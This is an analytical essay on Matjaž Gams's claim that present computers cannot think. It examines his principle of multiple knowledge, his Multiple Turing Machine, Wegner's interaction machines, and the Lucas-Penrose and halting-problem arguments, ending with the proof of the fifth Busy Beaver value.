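# Matjaž Gams on Turing machines, strong AI and whether human thinking exceeds computation

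## What Gams claims and the ideas it rests on

The Slovenian computer scientist Matjaž Gams holds that computers of the present design will never think, however fast they become, but that machines of a different design could. In *Weak intelligence*, Gams (2001) writes that computers will never think "(unless designed differently)". He works in the Department of Intelligent Systems at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Matjaž Gams*, he wrote a thesis on chess endgames in 1978, received a doctorate in machine learning in 1989, and has served on Slovenia's National Council as councillor for science and research.

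Gams formed his view when artificial intelligence had a poor reputation. In *Strong vs. Weak AI*, Gams (1995) looked back on two large projects of the 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation programme built computers around formal logic. CYC, an American project under Douglas Lenat, set out to write human common sense into a computer as logical sentences. By 1995 Lenat's team had entered about a million of them and expected to need at least ten million. Gams granted that both projects had produced something useful, but he compared them to dinosaurs and thought that neither could have led to an intelligent system. Many of his colleagues concluded, more mildly, that the field needed more knowledge and faster machines. Understanding why Gams thought speed would not help requires some theory of what computers can do at all.

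### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device with a head and an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At every step the head reads the symbol in front of it and, following a fixed table of rules, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and either continues or halts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, these devices are meant for studying what can and cannot be computed. The logician Alonzo Church named them "Turing machines" in a review of Turing's paper.

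A table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. Turing showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can read the rules of any other machine from its tape and carry them out. An ordinary computer works the same way, running different programs on the same hardware. Real computers have limited memory, so strictly they are weaker than a machine with an endless tape. Gams (2013), in *Alan Turing, Turing Machines and Stronger*, still takes the Turing machine as the right model of a digital computer. He finds the objection about memory superficial because memory is not what limits computers.

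The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any effective method can compute. An effective method is a step-by-step procedure that a clerk could follow with pencil and paper and no insight. Because that notion is informal, the thesis has no ordinary proof. The main evidence for it is that several logicians in the 1930s defined computability in quite different ways and arrived at the same class of functions.

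In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that neither Turing nor Church ever claimed that the Church-Turing thesis limits every possible machine, and he calls this common interpretation a myth. In *Weak Intelligence*, a web summary of his position, Gams writes that researchers of his persuasion contradict the thesis. On Copeland's reading they need not, because the thesis would still hold if a brain computed more than any Turing machine by some process other than an effective method. Gams comes close to this view himself when he adds that nothing is wrong with the thesis in formal domains.

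Turing also found a task that no Turing machine can do. Some programs plainly run for ever, such as a loop whose condition is always true, and others plainly stop. The halting problem asks for one program that gives the right verdict on every program and every input. Gams prints the proof that there is no such program as a few lines of code, in 1995 and again in 2013. Suppose that somebody has written `stops(x)`, which always finishes and correctly reports whether program x stops when its input is its own text. Anyone could then write a second program:

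`p(x): while stops(x): continue`

This program, p, loops forever if `stops(x)` returns "stops" and ends at once if it returns "does not stop". When p runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever `stops(p)` returns. Since `stops` can return only those two answers and both are wrong for p, `stops` cannot exist.

The theorem still allows for programs that give correct answers in a great many cases. A universal machine can also confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but it has no general way to establish that a program never will.

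### Three meanings of "stronger"

Gams often describes people, or the kind of machine he favors, as stronger than a Turing machine. "Stronger" can mean able to solve more problems, faster, or different in architecture, and an argument for one meaning does not support the others.

A machine that can compute something no Turing machine can is usually called a hypercomputer. Turing himself imagined one that can put yes-or-no questions to an oracle and always gets the right answer. Another is the accelerating Turing machine, which does each step in half the time of the one before. Gams (2012) explains it through the race between Achilles and the tortoise in *Alan M. Turing, izumitelj univerzalnega stroja* ("inventor of the universal machine"). If the first step takes one second, infinitely many steps take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 seconds. By then the machine has run all the steps of any program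 it was given and could report whether the program ever stopped. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, as Gams tells his readers.

A quantum computer handles some tasks far faster than a conventional one, but Gams notes that it can't solve anything a Turing machine couldn't solve in principle. According to Gams, the physicist David Deutsch at first thought otherwise but later gave the idea up. A large enough difference in speed may still be decisive in practice, since a calculation that outlasts the solar system is useless. Gams allows for this when he concludes that the brain is stronger than a computer either in principle or "in reality" for most everyday tasks. But faster hardware might close a gap in speed, and his opponents expect it to.

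Following the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, Gams also holds that two machines able to compute the same things may differ in how they are organised. One Turing machine can provably compute whatever many can compute in parallel, but the two arrangements still differ in engineering terms. A single processor that imitates many has to keep checking the state of each imitated process, which in Gams's view rules out truly asynchronous interaction with its surroundings. A fatal error in that processor also stops everything, whereas a network of separate processors might lose only one of its members. "The key is not in speed or time, but in the architecture," Gams wrote in 1995. A later paper, *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church-Turing thesis*, develops a related idea. It likens a Turing machine's work to a batch job, with all the input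 at the start and the result at the end, and argues that other kinds of process could show behaviour that no batch description can specify.

Each meaning needs its own evidence. The claim about reach would require a task that provably no Turing machine can perform, and then something that performs it. The claim about architecture would require evidence that the difference in organisation affects intelligence and not only, for example, reliability.

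Gams has not always meant the same thing by his thesis. In 1995 he left two possibilities open: that an ordinary Turing machine could be intelligent if its program contained enough interacting models, or that intelligence needs a stronger mechanism. The first concerns how a program is organized, and the second what a machine can compute. By 2013 he was asserting that humans are "computationally stronger than computers" and offering his own design, the Multiple Turing Machine, as a model of hypercomputing. This stronger claim can only be a hypothesis, given what he had conceded in his 2012 Slovene article for a general audience. He wrote there that he was convinced of his thesis but could not conclusively prove it, because nobody had found a task on which his design would beat a Turing machine. He said the same of people, writing that we all know we are much cleverer than the machine but cannot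 name a task that a Turing machine could not in principle solve as well.

### Strong AI, weak AI and mentalism

In his web summary, Gams distinguishes three positions by their answers to two questions. The first is whether computers can become intelligent. Supporters of strong AI, among whom he names the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, say yes, given faster computers. Supporters of weak AI, among whom he names the physicist Roger Penrose and himself, say no, unless computers are built in a significantly different way. Mentalists say never. The second question is whether machines can become intelligent. Both AI camps say yes, because humans are already a kind of machine, but the mentalists disagree. Gams describes the mentalists as placing the mind beyond the formal sciences or outside the material world.

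His definitions are more exact than these slogans. Strong AI is the view that purely algorithmic processes can produce intelligence "regardless of technology or architecture". Proponents of weak AI deny this and look to other sciences, including neuroscience, to improve on the computational approach. He sets aside both "strong strong AI", the extreme view that even thermostats have feelings, and "weak weak AI", the opposite extreme, that only humans can have feelings because only humans have souls.

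The division into strong and weak AI is rough, and Minsky fits it badly. Gams places him under strong AI but also credits him with ideas close to Gams's own, including the picture of the mind as a society of many simpler agents. Penrose and Gams both fall under weak AI, but they disagree about the brain. Penrose suspects that unusual physics in brain tissue gives people their advantage, while Gams assumes that the tissue is nothing special and that the advantage comes from how thinking processes interact with one another and with the world.

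Gams also uses the terms differently from the philosopher John Searle. For Searle, strong AI is the doctrine that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and weak AI is the use of computers as tools for studying minds. In his best-known argument, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any Chinese. Terry Winograd, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field, explained the difference in his preface to *Mind Versus Computer, Were Dreyfus and Winograd Right?* (1997), a collection that Gams edited with Marcin Paprzycki and Xindong Wu. Searle accepted that a machine might one day behave exactly like a person, but denied that it would have real intentionality, that is, thoughts that are truly about something. Winograd, like Gams, asks instead what one can build and how.

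That kind of question can be tested. Winograd accepted that a machine built on traditional lines would refute him if it met every practical test of human intelligence. Gams wrote that the simplest refutation of weak AI would instead be a truly intelligent system that contains a single model, and that an intelligent program merely running on a Turing machine would not be enough. This test has no clear outcome without a rule for counting models, which makes his 1995 position hard to refute, since a defender could find several models in almost any successful system.

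There are several positions between the extremes, and Gams takes a scale for them from Sloman's 1992 review of Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind*. The theses on this scale run from the strongest form of strong AI to the weakest, and all of them concern an "Undiscovered Algorithm of Intelligence".

| Thesis | What a mind requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The right algorithm and data, even in static form | A book that records everything in Einstein's brain |
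| T1a | The algorithm as a sequence of events in time | Loose sheets that happen to fall into a new story |
| T2 | Reliable causal links between the program and the process that runs it | Searle's room, where Sloman finds the link too loose |
| T3 | Many communicating processes, which may share one processor | A serial computer with time-sharing |
| T4 | Many processes on physically separate processors | A network of computers |
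| T5 | Powers beyond digital technology in at least some subsystems | Chemistry or biology |

The first two rows are easy to reject. A book does nothing unless something carries out what is in it, and paper that happens to fall the right way is not intelligent. Sloman leans towards somewhere around T3 and T4, because he thinks one algorithm on one processor is not enough, however complicated the algorithm. Both theses concern architecture, and only T5 would put intelligence beyond the reach of a Turing machine.

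T3 and T4 on this scale do not by themselves exclude "computers of the present design", because time-sharing was routine in 1995 and parallel computers already existed. This is a difficulty for Gams, who needs either T5 or an account of interaction that present machines fail to satisfy in order to exclude them. He attempts the second with the principle of multiple knowledge.

### Where Gams published the argument

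The principle first appeared in a 1991 paper that Gams wrote with Viljem Križman for *Informatica*, a computing journal based in Ljubljana. In its general form, the principle is that several models combined usually outperform one. The 1995 paper adds a stronger thesis, that intelligence requires several models.

"Strong vs. Weak AI" appeared in Informatica's special issue *Mind <> Computer* (1995), guest-edited by Gams, Paprzycki and Wu. The editors reprinted essays by Winograd and by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, early critics of AI. They asked whether these critics had been right all along, and replied, "We believe the answer is yes." The 1997 IOS Press book grew out of this issue and includes a revised chapter by Gams, "Is Weak AI Stronger than Strong AI?". The editors also published a dissenting contributor, Damjan Bojadžiev, who argued that Gödel's theorems limit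 humans and computers alike.

The Polish logician Witold Marciszewski reviewed the collection at length. In *Introduction to this Issue* (1998), he valued the debate but noticed that the book omits the essays its subtitle refers to. In a companion piece, *Were Dreyfus and Winograd Right?* (1998), he remarked that there was as yet no clear and realistic alternative to the approaches Winograd's essay rejects, whether or not they were naive. The remark applies equally to Gams, whose claim depends on the phrase "unless designed differently".

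Gams sets out his position most fully in *Weak intelligence* (2001), a 245-page book from Nova Science that also covers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics and has a chapter on replies from supporters of strong AI. The Slovene article followed in 2012, based on a lecture in Maribor that year, the centenary of Turing's birth. The position paper appeared in Informatica's *Vol 37, No 1 (2013)*, among the papers of a special issue honouring Turing.

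Gams had close ties to several of these venues. Informatica's anniversary issue, *AI in Slovenia* (2018), lists him as "Executive Editor – Editor in Chief". The rules on the same page require that at least two referees from outside the author's country accept each paper, that the executive editors examine the reviews, and that the paper carry the name of the editor who chose its referees. The 1995 paper carries Wu's name, as the last rule requires, but Wu edited the issue with Gams. Gams thanks two anonymous reviewers in the paper, and the guest editors stated that invited papers, including his, were refereed in the same way as the rest. The 2013 paper gives a date of receipt but no handling editor, which does not prove that it went unreviewed but leaves less evidence that it was reviewed.

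Gams's technical work on combining models circulated more widely. His list *Old Publications* includes papers on it in the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* (1991), an MIT Press volume (1994) and *Applied Intelligence* (1996). These papers are relevant to the general form of the principle, which can be measured, and much less to the thesis about intelligence.

The larger claim did draw outside criticism. The philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* published Charles Dunlop's eight-page review of *Mind Versus Computer* in 2000 and Gams's six-page reply, *The Turing machine may not be the universal machine*, in 2002. In the reply's abstract, Gams asks whether a Turing machine can model the mind. He writes that those who find such questions irrelevant need not read the book, and those who find them relevant perhaps need not read Dunlop's review. He thus defends the question without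 answering it. The reply's title, with its "may not be", is also milder than the book heading of the year before, in which computers "will never think".

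## Whether several interacting programs can do more than one Turing machine

The principle of multiple knowledge began as practical advice about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as patients by diagnosis. In *The Principle of Multiple Knowledge*, Gams and Križman (1991) observed that people facing a hard decision form expert groups and check one source against another, while most programs relied on a single body of knowledge. They advised programmers to build several knowledge bases and use them together, "as long as they reasonably cooperate".

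By 1995 Gams had split the principle into two theses. The general thesis is that in real-life domains "it is generally better to construct and combine several models" of a problem, each from a different viewpoint, than to build only one. Gams adds the condition that somebody, such as a human expert, can design a reasonable way to combine them. The strong thesis is that multiple semantic models, roughly models that represent part of the world, are "an integral and necessary part of intelligence in any machine or being". Gams does not consider them sufficient for intelligence.

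He offered the principle as AI's counterpart to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he describes as dividing the world of atomic particles from that of large objects. The comparison overstates the similarity. Under Heisenberg's principle, the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is never less than h/4π, where h is Planck's constant. This applies to objects of every size, although the effect on large ones is too small to notice. Gams does not say how much multiplicity a program needs to become capable of intelligence.

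### Evidence that combining models helps

Gams explains the general thesis by saying that every model forces its own structure on the data, including the noise. Someone building a model cannot easily tell whether its structure will suit new cases, and different models tend to suit different kinds of case.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual models it combines. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If the models always err on the same cases, the vote does no better than any one of them. If their errors are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35.2% of the time.

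When two models disagree, there is no majority, so a program that combines them must choose one. According to Gams, his average-case calculations showed that this choice need only be slightly better than chance, with a success rate of around 0.6. To see where such a figure can come from, let A be the share of cases that only the first model gets right, and B the share that only the second gets right. If the program picks the right model in a fraction q of these cases, it beats the first model when q(A + B) > A, or q > A/(A + B). The threshold is 50% if the two models are equally good, and 60% if A is 15% and B is 10%.

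Gams and Križman also ran simulations. A typical one generated 10,000 tasks, on which simulated methods gave random answers with a fixed accuracy, usually 50%, and attached a confidence figure to each answer. In one series the confidence figure was random except in a tenth of cases, where it was set high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The combined program always chose the answer with the highest confidence figure. One method was right 50.1% of the time, two together 52.3%, five 54.5% and thirty 55.7%. After more than 2,000 such tests, Gams and Križman concluded that combining methods can help significantly when confidence correlates with accuracy, no method is much worse than the best, and the methods are not too similar.

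Whether real programs meet those conditions has to be tested. In *Benchmarking Indicates Relevance of Multiple Knowledge* (1994), Gams reports testing about 20 systems over seven years on two sets of records from cancer patients in Ljubljana, one with 150 lymphography cases in nine classes and the other with 339 primary tumours in 22 classes. His own system, GINESYS, combined two programs that learn from past cases. One writes short if-then rules. The other, a naive Bayes classifier, multiplies the probabilities for each of the patient's attributes as though the attributes were independent. When the two proposed different diagnoses, GINESYS followed the rules if they seemed reliable enough and naive Bayes otherwise.

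Gams trained the programs on 70% of the cases and tested them on the rest, averaging over ten random splits. On the lymphography data, the rules alone were right 67.4% of the time, naive Bayes 68.6% and GINESYS 70.5%. On the tumour data, the figures were 45.9%, 50.1% and 52.0%. He then varied the settings, the amount of training data and the amount of noise. Some version of GINESYS came first in all but three of 167 such averages, typically by about 1%.

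Gams calls this result statistically highly significant, although no single comparison of ten tests was. But all 167 averages come from the same two groups of patients, so they are not independent. The count also excludes tests with very little training data or more than 20% added noise. In the noisiest lymphography test, which scrambled about half the values, the rules alone scored 25.4% and GINESYS scored 21.1%.

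In the same paper, Gams reports learning in 1990 of an improved naive Bayes program by B. Cestnik that outscored GINESYS on both sets of records. He put it inside GINESYS, and the combination did worse than Cestnik's program alone. After he changed two thresholds, the combination did better, by 1.3 percentage points on lymphography and 0.8 on tumours. A defender of the general thesis can always explain a failure like the first one by saying that the combination was not "reasonable". Gams also argues that naive Bayes itself contains several knowledge bases, one for each attribute, so by his count the program that beat GINESYS was also multiple.

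Combining models can also reveal that the data are not enough to answer a question. Gams and Križman used a well-known exercise in which a program must learn what an arch is from four examples. An existing program, FOIL, returned a single rule, that one upright supports the top block and the two uprights do not touch. That rule would accept a structure whose second upright supports nothing. GINESYS found an equally good rule that mentions only the other upright. A user who sees both rules can tell that the examples do not establish that an arch needs two supports.

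All this makes the general thesis plausible as engineering advice, but the evidence for the strong thesis is weaker. Gams cites groups of experts who outperform single experts, research on split-brain patients (in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain), and Gerald Edelman's theory that groups of neurons compete. These examples suggest that human intelligence has many parts, but they do not establish that intelligence requires them. Gams also hypothesizes that the human race owes its success to the rise of multiplicity in the brain. He mentions the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics as a possible theoretical background, but the classifier experiments do not depend on it.

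### From better models to a stronger machine

The classifiers ran on ordinary computers, and one version of GINESYS ran on an IBM PC. A Turing machine could therefore do everything they did, however accurate they were, so their success cannot be evidence that several programs together can do more than one Turing machine.

In 1995 Gams did not treat the advantage of using several models as evidence that interacting programs can do more than one Turing machine. He accepted that any set of models can be turned, with more or less effort, into one model that performs just as well. But he claimed that, in general, nobody can learn that single model without first building several. In experiments with N. Karba and M. Drobnič, he found that merging the models afterwards made them simpler and more accurate.

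This is a problem for the strong thesis, because Gams had said that an intelligent system with a single model would refute him. His own argument implies that anyone who built an intelligent system out of many models could merge them into one model that performs equally well. He could reply that the merged model still owes its intelligence to the many that went into it, but the thesis would then be about how people or programs construct intelligent systems rather than what such systems must contain.

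In 1995 Gams left open two possibilities, a "multiple enough" program on a Turing machine or a new mechanism, and by 2001 he had moved towards the second. In his web summary, he argues that a human being has surprisingly few genes and that a neuron does little more than switch on and off, so the power must come from how these parts interact. He concludes that people are slower than computers but "in principle stronger computing mechanisms". In 2013 he wrote that the mechanism in present computers "cannot provide the multiple computations" that his principle requires.

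The classifier results concern accuracy, so they don't justify this change. The later texts add an argument about interaction by the computer scientist Peter Wegner, which appeared two years after Gams's 1995 paper. The contents list of *Weak intelligence* includes a section titled "Is Interaction Stronger than Algorithms?".

### The Multiple Turing Machine and its debt to Wegner

Gams's design consists of two universal Turing machines, M and N, each with a program written in symbols. An instruction in M's program may make M alter a symbol in N's program. N then follows the altered program and may in turn alter M's. Meanwhile, both receive information from what Gams calls the open outside world. The 2013 paper describes the machine in words and a diagram, but doesn't give the formal rules that would determine, for example, what happens when M rewrites an instruction that N is carrying out.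 Gams adds that multiplicity may or may not involve parallel operation, and that the essential idea is interaction.

Gams (2012), in *Alan M. Turing, izumitelj univerzalnega stroja*, compares two interacting programs to two people in conversation, each influencing the other. He says Wegner was the first to publish the claim that interaction is stronger than an algorithm.

Wegner (1997) notes that a Turing machine, as Turing defined it, has all its input on the tape at the start and does not interact with the outside world while it runs. Driving home is different because the driver must respond to traffic that nobody could have written down beforehand. Wegner defines an "interaction machine" as a Turing machine with added input and output, and claims that its behaviour does not reduce to that of a Turing machine. He argues formally that no finite tape can represent the input, because an adversary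 outside the machine's control can always add more.

Wegner's simplest interaction machine repeats whatever it receives. He compares it to a person who knows no chess but plays two masters at once, copying each master's moves onto the other's board. This person can win half the games and looks like an expert to either opponent, but the masters supply all the chess knowledge. Wegner accepts this and describes such machines as harnessing the computing power of their environment.

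Wegner also states that parallel and distributed computation is algorithmic when nothing outside the system takes part. This is awkward for Gams, because two machines that rewrite only each other's programs would then gain no extra power, even on Wegner's theory. Any extra power has to come from the outside world, which a single interaction machine could also use.

*Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a critique that the University of Edinburgh gave to students, argues that whether two communicating agents count as an algorithm or an interaction machine depends on where the observer draws the boundary. A model that includes both agents is algorithmic, and one that treats either agent as the other's environment is interactive. Applied to Gams's design, this means that M is interactive if N counts as outside it and that M and N together form an algorithm, but what the machines do is the same under either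 description.

### One machine in place of two

The standard objection to the Multiple Turing Machine is that one machine can simulate both M and N. The single machine stores both programs, the contents of both tapes, and each machine's state and head position. It looks up M's next instruction, makes the change M would make, and updates the stored state and head position. It then does the same for N, and continues to alternate between them. If one of M's instructions alters N's program, the single machine alters its stored copy before taking N's next step. It can do this because a program is a string of symbols, which a Turing machine can rewrite. If M and N run at different speeds, the single machine can take their steps in a different order. A closed pair can therefore compute only what one machine can.

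Gams met a version of this objection at conferences, where critics told him that a Turing machine with several tapes is equivalent to one with a single tape. He replies in his web summary that the essential difference is "multiple programs interacting with one another". His design does differ in this way from a multi-tape machine, which has only one program. But the simulation copies the programs and every change they make to each other, so his reply does not answer the objection.

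An open pair needs a separate argument, because no simulation can predict what input it will receive from outside. The computer scientists Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, gave an example in reply to a later paper by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach. In it, people teach a computer by typing to it throughout its working life, and a device records every keystroke on paper tape. A second, identical computer running the same program then reads the tape, passes through the same states and produces the same output. The tape is finite because every real computer works for a finite time.

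Wegner could answer that nobody can make this recording until the conversation is over, and that what people type often depends on the computer's last reply. The recording covers only one of the many conversations an interactive machine could have. Cockshott and Michaelson's second argument deals with this better. They take an ordinary Turing machine with separate tapes for input, output and working, and change its program so that instead of halting, it returns to the start and reads more input, keeping its working tape. The result behaves like a "persistent Turing machine", the standard formal version of Wegner's idea. Each step still follows a fixed table of rules, and the machine is unusual only in that its program never ends.

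Some of the disagreement is about what "computability" means. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, point out that Wegner's definition differs markedly from the classical one. Wegner accepts that Turing machines can carry out any algorithm and denies only that algorithms account for everything computers do. That position is compatible with the Church-Turing thesis as Church and Turing meant it.

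Input can still extend what a machine can print. If the outside world supplied the correct answers to every case of the halting problem, one after another, a machine that merely copied them would print a list that no isolated Turing machine could produce. But one machine could copy the answers as well as two. The Multiple Turing Machine would have an advantage of its own only if the pair could do something with the same input that a single machine could not, and the alternating simulation rules that out.

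Gams also replies that an open, truly interactive environment cannot be formalised and makes it possible to solve tasks "in principle better than with the Turing machine". But whether the environment can be formalised is a fact about the environment, not about the machine placed in it. Gams also gives software agents on the Internet as an example of something stronger in principle than a stand-alone computer, yet those agents run on computers of the present design. If being connected to an open world makes a machine stronger, present computers already have that strength, and Gams loses his reason for saying that they will never think unless they are redesigned.

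Cockshott and Michaelson also describe what would persuade them that a new model exceeds the Turing machine. It would at least have to decide every case of some problem, such as halting, for which a Turing machine can only confirm the positive answers, and somebody would have to be able to build it. Gams offered no such problem, and in his 2012 concession he wrote only that nobody could find one yet. The "yet" is too hopeful, because the simulation proves that no closed pair can solve such a problem. In the 2013 paper, he bases his claim that people are stronger than computers on the halting problem, and that argument does not depend on the Multiple Turing Machine.

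The design gains little speed. One processor that alternates between two programs needs about twice as long as two processors working side by side, plus some time for bookkeeping. The extra time could matter for a machine that must react to traffic, but a somewhat faster processor would make up the difference.

Gams has a better case on architecture. Cockshott and Michaelson concede that an isolated computer differs in practice from an open one. They imagine a computer with a blank disk and a starting program of 2¹⁹ bits, or 64 kilobytes. However long it runs without input, the information on its disk and in its output can never exceed the information in the program by more than one bit. A computer that takes in data from the world has no such limit. Intelligence may well require such openness, and it may also require several models that correct one another, as the strong thesis holds. A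 program on an ordinary computer can meet both requirements. If they are what matters, Gams's first suggestion of 1995 was the better one, and "unless designed differently" need only mean "unless programmed differently".

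## Whether Gödel's theorem and the halting problem put humans above computers

To show that people exceed Turing machines, Gams needs a task that people can do and no Turing machine can. Turing's 1930s proof about the halting problem and the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 both seem to provide one. In 1995 Gams discussed both results and judged it an open question whether people exceed Turing machines. In 2013 he used the halting problem to conclude that they do.

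### The Lucas-Penrose argument

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated precisely enough that a computer can check every derivation. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that can express the arithmetic of whole numbers, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F has no proof of this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F). Under a slightly stronger condition, it cannot prove the negation of G(F) either.

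In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that people can see that G(F), the Gödel sentence of a formal system F, is true, because it amounts to the claim that F cannot prove it, and F cannot. Penrose extended the argument in 1989. If a mathematician's thinking followed some algorithm, however complicated, somebody could construct the Gödel sentence for that algorithm. The mathematician would see that the sentence is true, although the algorithm cannot prove it, and so could not be just following the algorithm. Gams adds that probably every science student can follow this reasoning, and he assumes that everyone could in principle. Since people can also carry out by hand whatever a Turing machine does, they would have all of its powers and at least one more.

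The most damaging objection on Gams's list is that nobody can see that G(F) is true without knowing that F is consistent. An inconsistent system of the usual kind can prove every sentence, including G(F), which makes G(F) false. Gödel's reasoning therefore establishes only that G(F) is true if F is consistent. A standard system of arithmetic can prove that conditional statement about itself, but it cannot prove its own consistency. A person has an advantage only if they know that F is consistent, and Gams cites the logician George Boolos and three other critics who denied that anyone can prove this for a powerful system such as ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. Consistency is even harder to establish for an algorithm that describes all of a person's reasoning, because it would have to include the person's mistakes.

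Gams also lists the objection that people may accept G(F) by fallible methods. A computer could use fallible methods too. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, quotes Turing's 1951 remark that a mathematician who sometimes finds an entirely new method will unavoidably make mistakes as well. Another objection is that a stronger formal system can prove what F cannot. Rapaport makes the same point with two computers, the second of which proves the first one's Gödel sentence. The stronger system has an unprovable sentence of its own, but a person who relies on that system is no better off. Rapaport writes that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

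Penrose tried to answer the consistency objection in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, and Penrose (1996) restated the argument in reply to critics. Let "I am F" mean that F contains every method of mathematical proof open to people, and let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an assumption. A mathematician can then reason as follows. If I am F, then F proves only truths, because I trust my own methods of proof. F′ must then also prove only truths, so G(F′) is true and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove it too, and this contradiction means that I am not F.

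The philosopher David Chalmers objected that nobody can be certain of their own soundness without contradiction. Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if one considers only claims that some particular computation never halts. He described an imaginary system that asserts exactly the true claims of this kind and can safely trust itself. But he notes that this system is an oracle, not a computer, so the example shows only that self-trust is possible for something more powerful than a Turing machine. It gives no reason to think people are like that. The "I" in Penrose's argument is also an idealized mathematician, whereas Gams's conclusion is about actual people.

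### Sloman's objection and Bojadžiev's answer

In his 1992 review of Penrose, Sloman denied that there is a definite truth about G(F) for anyone to see. If F can prove neither G(F) nor its negation, a logician can add either one to F as an axiom without causing a contradiction. So G(F) is true in some structures that satisfy F's axioms and false in others. Sloman concluded that G(F) does not mean what it seems to mean.

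According to Gams, Damjan Bojadžiev showed in a 1995 reply that this conclusion is unjustified. Gams himself explains that a proof outside F establishes that G(F) is true of the natural numbers if F is consistent. The negation of G(F) amounts to the claim that some number encodes a proof of G(F). None of the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... encodes such a proof, so a structure in which G(F) is false must contain extra "numbers" beyond all of these. People who talk about arithmetic mean the ordinary numbers, and G(F) has a definite meaning when it is about those.

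This answers Sloman, but it still assumes that F is consistent, so the earlier objection stands. Bojadžiev defended the meaning of G(F) without committing himself to Penrose's conclusion. Marciszewski (1998), in *A Debate on Strong AI critically examined*, counts him among the supporters of strong AI. Bojadžiev and Gams returned to the dispute in a joint addendum in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1998.

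In 1995 Gams called Penrose's version an interesting hypothesis that was "not proven". He added that several attempts to disprove it formally had turned out to be wrong, though he describes the refutation of only one, Sloman's. He also granted that special formal systems could quite probably duplicate Penrose's reasoning about truth, which would mean that a machine could do what Penrose thinks only people can do.

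### The halting argument of 2013

The 2013 paper has no such reservation. Gams argues in two short paragraphs, which contain these steps:

1. A Turing machine cannot solve the halting problem.
2. It can solve the problem if it receives additional information.
3. People can solve the problem without that information.
4. In the same circumstances, therefore, only hypercomputers and people can solve it.
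5. So people are "computationally stronger than computers".

Turing proved the first step, and an oracle that supplies the answers would make the second true. The argument then depends on the third. Gams writes that "some authors have claimed" it, without naming them or giving a demonstration, and in the next paragraph he treats it as a fact. Shortly before, he cites Penrose for a weaker claim, that human mechanisms are either stronger in principle or so different in practice that computers cannot compete.

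Even a successful Lucas-Penrose argument would not establish the third step. It would show that people can recognize one true sentence that a given machine cannot prove, whereas solving the halting problem requires the right answer for every program. The step also conflicts with Gams's Slovene article of 2012, the year he submitted this paper, because the halting problem would be the kind of task he conceded there that nobody could name.

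People can decide whether many particular programs halt. But for any single program, either a program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs for ever" also gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. A machine can do the same for any finite list of programs, because it can store the answers in a table. A finite record of human successes, however long, therefore cannot prove that people do something no Turing machine can.

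Solving the halting problem would take a method that works for every program, including programs too long to read in a lifetime. If somebody could write that method down as exact instructions, a Turing machine could follow them, but Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve the problem. So the method would have to depend on some insight that nobody can turn into instructions.

### Testing the claim on small Turing machines

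Human performance on hard cases may still give some indication of whether people have such an insight. The Busy Beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, provides cases in order of size. A Turing machine has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it does next. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine with two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

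Anyone who knows S(n) can decide which n-state machines halt from a blank tape by running each for S(n) steps. Any machine still running after that will never stop. S(n) is therefore an example of the "additional information" in Gams's second step. No program can compute S(n) for every n, since such a program would solve the halting problem.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the maximum for four-state machines, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum for five. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but after ignoring duplicates and irrelevant differences, they had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Hundreds of people took part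 online, most of them outside universities. They wrote "deciders", programs that each settle the question for a large family of machines.

None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys completed the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

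Finding the proof for S(5) took great human ingenuity, but a Turing machine could in principle have found the same proof by generating every possible Coq proof in order of length and checking each one. It could do the same for anything people prove from a fixed set of axioms. People would exceed it only if they could keep recognising correct new axioms in a way no program could match, and the proof for S(5) did not require that.

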